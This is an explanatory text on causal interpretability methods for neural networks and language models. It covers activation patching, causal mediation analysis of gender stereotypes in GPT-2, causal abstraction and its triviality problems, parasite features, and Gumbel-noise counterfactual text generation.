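Language models contain other kinds of components, which also have exact equations. A bank has all the equations of its own network, but it would have to estimate the equations that describe a customer's life. The network's equations contain no background terms, so the same input always produces the same internal values. Researchers can therefore intervene on any unit and run the network again.

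Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that they can observe the same sentence under any intervention they like. It is still hard to describe what the network does in terms people can understand. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine scientists who can record and alter every neuron in a brain. These scientists would still have to work out what the neurons compute, and researchers who study neural networks are in much the same position.

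### Two networks with identical decisions

Suppose a lender's form has two yes-or-no questions, with answers a and b, and the lender approves an application only if both answers are 1. Two small networks could implement this rule. In the copying network, unit 1 holds a and unit 2 holds b, and the network approves if both units hold 1. In the adding network, unit 1 holds a + b, and the network approves if unit 1 holds 2.

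Both networks make the same decision on each of the four possible applications, so their counterfactual explanations are the same. Either network would have approved an applicant with answers (0, 1) if a had been 1.

Now run each network on (0, 1), but replace unit 1 with the value it takes on (1, 0):

| | Copying network | Adding network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 on (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Units on (0, 1), before the replacement | Unit 1 is 0, unit 2 is 1 | Unit 1 is 1 |
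| Units on (0, 1), after the replacement | Unit 1 is 1, unit 2 is 1 | Unit 1 is 1 |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

In the copying network, the replacement combines a from one application with b from the other, which gives two ones. In the adding network, the sum is 1 for both applications, so the replacement makes no difference.

A similar experiment could distinguish the two bank programs that refuse anyone with a low income or a past default. One program checks both facts at once, and the other skips the income check if it finds a default. For a man with both problems, a researcher could set the default check to "passed" and hold the income check at its original result. The program that skips the income check would then approve him, because that check never ran and so never failed. The other program would still refuse him. Changing his application could not reveal this difference, because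 both programs refuse the same applications.

### Interchange interventions

The replacement in this example is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers. They suppose that it first adds x and y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. They test this as follows:

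1. Run the network on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the value at L.
2. Run it on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6.
3. During the second run, replace the value at L with the recorded one.
4. Let the network finish and read its output.

If L holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L holds only x, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if L holds the sum of all three numbers, it should be 15. An output of 6 would suggest that the network does not use L, or that it uses something at L that is the same for both inputs.

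One correct prediction is weak evidence for a hypothesis, because different hypotheses often predict the same output. The lender's four possible applications give 16 pairs of base and source. If a researcher wrongly believed that unit 1 of the adding network holds a, she would still predict the decision correctly after 12 of the 16 replacements, a score of 75%. Researchers call this score interchange intervention accuracy, and a hypothesis has to reach 100% to describe the network exactly.

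### Which parts carry an effect

Causal mediation analysis uses such replacements to measure how much of an effect passes through a particular part of a system. In an example that Vig and colleagues take from Pearl, a drug affects patients' health directly but also gives them headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin affects their health too, so the drug also has an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator.

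Vig and colleagues treated parts of GPT-2, an early language model, as mediators of gender stereotypes. They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word:

y = P(he) / P(she)

For this prompt, y was 3.1% / 22.4% ≈ 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", it rose to 31.5% / 2.4% ≈ 13.1. They then defined three effects, each as a proportional change from the original value of y:

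- The total effect is the change in y when "man" replaces "nurse". Here it is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.
- The direct effect of the same edit, for a given mediator, is the change in y when that mediator keeps the value it had with "nurse".
- The indirect effect is the change in y when the prompt still contains "nurse" but the mediator takes the value it would have with "man".

The indirect effect is thus the result of an interchange intervention, with "nurse" in the base input and "man" in the source.

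Vig and colleagues tested individual neurons with 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. The total effect averaged 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in a version with random weights, so the stereotypes came from training. Replacing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as replacing all of them. But the effects of replacing neurons one at a time added up to only 4.0, so testing each neuron separately would have missed most of the effect.

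The researchers also studied attention heads, the components that move information between words. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring", if "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming", if "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect passed through each head. Replacing ten of the small model's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of replacing all 144.

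These results apply to prompts selected because the model showed a stereotype. Vig and colleagues discarded prompts with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. This left 87 of 160 prompts and raised the small model's average total effect from 0.12 to 0.25. They found a similar concentration in a few heads in two other models that predict the next word, but mixed results in models such as BERT, which fill in missing words.

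Later methods for locating facts and behaviours in language models, such as path patching and causal tracing, use the same logic, as Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*.

### What role a part plays

Mediation analysis shows how much of an effect passes through a component, but not what the component represents. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing the network with a simpler causal model that people can understand.

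For the network that adds three numbers, the simpler model might have a variable S := x + y and an output S + z. The researcher chooses an alignment, which says where in the network S is stored, and then performs the same interchange intervention on the network and on the simpler model. The simpler model is an abstraction of the network under this alignment if

output of the simpler model (base, S from source) = output of the network (base, L from source)

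for every base and source, and if the equivalent condition holds for any other internal variables.

Geiger and colleagues tested this on a harder task, in which a network classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every silly professor sells not every book" neither implies nor contradicts "every silly professor sells not every chair". They already had a causal model that solves the task, because they had used it to label the sentence pairs. The model computes how matching parts of the two sentences, such as "book" and "chair", are related, and combines these relations step by step.

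A version of BERT trained on this task answered 88.5% of the test questions correctly, while a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, answered 46.3%. To find out whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the causal model, the researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly. For each candidate location, they ran interchange interventions on all million ordered pairs of these examples. They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every replacement gave the result the causal model predicted.

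Almost every intermediate step in the causal model had a location in BERT where the predictions held for a substantial group of examples. The groups were much smaller for the BiLSTM. Even for BERT, the predictions held only within these groups, so the causal model describes the network's behaviour on some inputs but not others.

The experiment also showed that a network can contain information at a location where it has no influence on the output. Geiger and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's activations. The probes could detect the relation between the sentences' objects at nearly every location tested, but interchange interventions showed that BERT used it at only a few of them.

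Researchers can also impose a causal structure instead of looking for one. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a training method that rewards a network for responding to interchange interventions as a chosen causal model would.

### Concepts spread over several units

A concept can be spread across several units. Suppose a third network stores a + b in one unit and a − b in another. Half their sum is a, and half their difference is b. A researcher can convert the two units into these coordinates, replace a with its value from the source, and convert back. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, this changes the units from 1 and −1 to 2 and 0, which are their values for the application (1, 1).

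The conversion is called an alignment map. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which map to use. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a map by gradient descent. The method adjusts a rotation of the activations until replacing chosen coordinates produces the outputs that the simpler causal model predicts. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

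This makes the method practical for large language models, but it also means researchers train part of the experiment to produce the result they hope to find.

### Three kinds of intervention compared

Counterfactual explanations, causal recourse and experiments inside a network all use interventions, but on different things:

| | Input counterfactual | Causal recourse | Internal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
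| What changes | The model's input | Something in the person's life | A value inside the model during a run |
| Whose causal structure it assumes | The model's, as a single equation from input to output | The person's world | The model's, part by part |
| Known or estimated | Known to anyone who can run the model, at least as a function | Mostly estimated | The equations are known, but what the parts represent is a hypothesis |
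| Can rerunning the model check the claim? | Yes | Only the decision about the predicted profile, not whether the person will reach it | Yes for the effect of the change, only partly for the interpretation |
| What it tells the affected person | Which different application would have succeeded | What she could do to succeed | Little directly, but an expert could use it to show how the model reached its decision |

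An applicant who was refused a loan cannot perform an interchange intervention, because she does not have the model's weights, and the result would not tell her what to do next. The method might help an auditor who suspects discrimination. If a lender's network is not given applicants' ethnicity but estimates it from other data, the auditor might find where the network stores this estimate, replace it with the estimate for another applicant, and see whether the decision changes. The strength of this evidence would depend on whether the auditor has correctly identified what that part of the network represents.

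### Activations that never occur naturally

An interchange intervention takes a value that the network produced for one input and inserts it among values from another, so the combination may be one that no input produces. Suppose the copying network stored a second copy of a in unit 3. Units 1 and 3 would agree for every real applicant. If a researcher replaced only unit 1, the two units could disagree, and the decision would depend on how the network handles a mismatch that no real applicant produces. Counterfactual explanations have a similar problem with implausible profiles.

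Activation patching relies on several assumptions, according to *Position* (2026), a paper about unstated assumptions in this field. One is that the replacement does not activate a pathway the network normally leaves unused. Another is that the components under study account for all the causal pathways involved. The paper mentions a 2023 study of GPT-2 that did not state the second assumption.

An unnatural activation is not misleading if its unusual part does not affect later layers. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Parasite Features*, Satchel Grant and colleagues distinguished these harmless cases in 2025 from pernicious ones, in which the unusual activations trigger behaviour that does not occur in ordinary runs.

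### Several mechanisms that fit

More than one description of a network can get a perfect score. In the adding network, replacing unit 1 always produces the source's decision. This would happen whether unit 1 held the number of ones or only the decision, so both hypotheses correctly predict all 16 replacements.

These two descriptions are compatible because the number of ones determines the decision and only adds detail. In other cases, the alternatives are different algorithms. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can match the same network. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), there is also always a trivial description in which a single variable performs the whole computation and any others are constant. This description fits the network perfectly but explains nothing about how it works.

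The problem becomes much worse if the alignment map can be of any kind. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some map will then align any network with any algorithm for the same task. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
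- every layer can produce every output, given suitable activations;
- the network has enough units and layers to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations in each layer then identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can use them to recover the base and the source, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and set activations that make the network give that answer. The map therefore computes the answer, and the network only has to output it.

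The adding network does not meet these assumptions. It computes 1 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), which loses information, so no map can make it look as if it stores a and b separately. But large language models seem to come close to meeting the assumption that no information is lost, and Sutter and colleagues prove that language models with random weights almost always meet it if we ignore rounding.

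They also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names repeat in their original order. They used Pythia, a family of small language models with public copies from different stages of training.

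With a complicated non-linear map, the algorithm matched a 410-million-parameter Pythia model almost perfectly at every stage, even when its weights were still random. The model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The algorithm also matched smaller models that never learned the task. A close match is therefore no evidence that a network uses an algorithm unless the map is limited in some way.

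### Replies to the triviality argument

Geiger and colleagues (2025) relate this problem to an older one in philosophy. If any matching between a physical system's states and a computer program's states is allowed, the claim that the system runs the program becomes trivial. Many philosophers concluded that the matching needs stricter rules. Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which matchings to allow is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

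An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. When they trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, interchange intervention accuracy was low. A map that works only on the names it was trained on has probably memorised facts about them instead of finding a variable that the model uses. But testing on new inputs is not a complete answer, because in their other tests the maps generalised to new inputs even for networks with random weights.

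Another option is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the Pythia experiment, the score for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance on the task, as one would expect if the maps reflected a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also miss anything a network stores non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks do this. More flexible maps can avoid that problem, but they may appear to show a mechanism that the network does not have.

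### Linear maps can also mislead

In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter and colleagues show that restricting the map to linear functions is not always enough. They start with a language model that correctly uses singular and plural verbs, then imagine adding one unit that records whether the subject is male or female. This unit is not connected to anything later in the model, so the subject's gender cannot affect the verb.

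Suppose the new unit is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Another value in the model controls the verb, which is plural if this value is positive. Both words are singular, so the value is −0.5 for each:

| | Gender unit | Verb value | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" (base) | −1 | −0.5 | Singular |
| "The woman" (source) | 1 | −0.5 | Singular |
| After replacing the combined direction | 0 | 0.5 | Plural |

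The researcher replaces the base's activation along a direction halfway between the gender and verb values with the source's activation. The source is higher along this direction because its gender unit is higher. The replacement adds half of this difference to the verb value, which rises from −0.5 to 0.5. The verb becomes plural, and gender appears to control it, although only the alignment map connects the two. The paper calls such a false finding a parasite feature.

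This requires only one direction that separates the inputs, another that steers the output, and enough distance between the groups of inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can then connect the two directions, even if they are unrelated in the model. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can also connect them.

They also found a more realistic case. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of two-digit addition problems correctly. Other researchers had proposed that such models might keep a variable for carrying the one. For "27 and 64", where the ones digits add up to 11, this variable would be 1 and the answer 91. Replacing it with 0, its value for "18 and 11", should change the answer to 81.

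Earlier attempts with rotations had not found such a variable. Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible linear map, and the replacements then worked well in several layers. By the usual standard, this result would count as finding the carry.

They then deleted the two dimensions of the model's activations that the map had identified. If the model used them to carry the one, its accuracy should have fallen sharply. It fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The researchers acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence but not proof that the model does not need these dimensions. The result also does not show that the model has no carry variable elsewhere.

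Researchers disagree about when such findings are false. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a similar illusion in 2024, involving one direction that has no effect on the output and another that is normally dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction with no effect of its own is not necessarily a fault, because a network's real representation of a concept may lie partly along such a direction. Sutter and colleagues avoid relying on this point by calling a finding parasitic only if the two directions are causally unrelated in the model, though they admit that this is hard to define precisely.

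Researchers have responded to these problems by looking beyond a single score. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes sorting inputs into groups within which interchange interventions work as predicted, then training a classifier to assign new inputs to these groups. This shows where a proposed mechanism fails and can suggest how to improve it. But it would not by itself expose a parasite feature, because interventions on such a feature can also work as predicted.

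### Holding a language model's randomness fixed

Language models usually sample their words at random, so rerunning one after an intervention gives a new sample, not the text it would have written the first time under that intervention. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) treats the randomness as a set of background terms, which makes it possible to calculate a true structural counterfactual.

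At each step, a language model gives every possible next token w a score, and the probability of a token is proportional to exp(score). One way to sample from these probabilities is to add random noise to each score and take the token with the highest total:

next token := the w with the largest score(w) + U(w)

If each U(w) is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, this method produces each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The U terms are then the only source of randomness in the text.

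Abduction, action and prediction now work as they do for a loan applicant. The researcher infers which values of U could have produced the observed text, changes the model, and generates text again with the same values. Usually many values of U could have produced the text, so the researcher draws from them at random.

The method can also be applied to a change in the prompt, such as the question about two nurses. GPT-3.5 chose the younger applicant in 74% of runs, and in 30% after the researchers swapped the applicants' genders. If the model chooses between just two possible answers, it picks the younger applicant when

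U(older) − U(younger) < ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of that answer. The threshold is 1.05 for the original prompt and −0.85 for the altered one.

Suppose the model chose the younger applicant on the original prompt. The difference in noise must then have been below 1.05. The chance that it was also below −0.85 is 0.30 / 0.74, or about 41%, so there is a 59% chance that the answer would have been different. If the model chose the older applicant instead, the difference must have been at least 1.05, and therefore above −0.85, so the answer would have been the same.

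Overall, the swap changes the answer in 44% of cases when the noise stays the same, compared with about 60% for two independent runs, where some of the differences are due to chance.

These results depend on the assumption about the noise. Another program could draw a number V between 0 and 1 and choose the younger applicant when V is below 0.74 on the original prompt, but when V is above 0.70 on the altered one. The probabilities would still be 74% and 30%, but if the model had chosen the younger applicant on the original prompt, there would be only a 5% chance that it would have done so on the altered one. No number of runs could show which assumption is right, just as no trial can show what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment.

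Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose Gumbel noise partly because it fits a well-known psychological model of choice, proposed by Louis Thurstone in 1927, and partly because it is simple. A company that runs a language model could instead record and reuse the random numbers its software used. The counterfactual would then describe that software's actual sampling method.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B to study common ways of altering a model, such as editing a fact it has learned or steering its activations. Because the method holds the noise fixed, any difference between the original and new text comes from the alteration. They found side effects even when the alteration was meant to be narrow. For example, interventions on gender also changed completions of unrelated prompts.

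*Gumbel Machine* (2026) generates counterfactual versions of students' writing. It uses a language model in place of the student and infers the noise that would have led the model to produce the student's text. Reusing that noise keeps the new version close to the original, and the user can adjust how close. But students do not write by adding Gumbel noise to scores, so the result is what the model would have produced, which may differ from what the student would have written.
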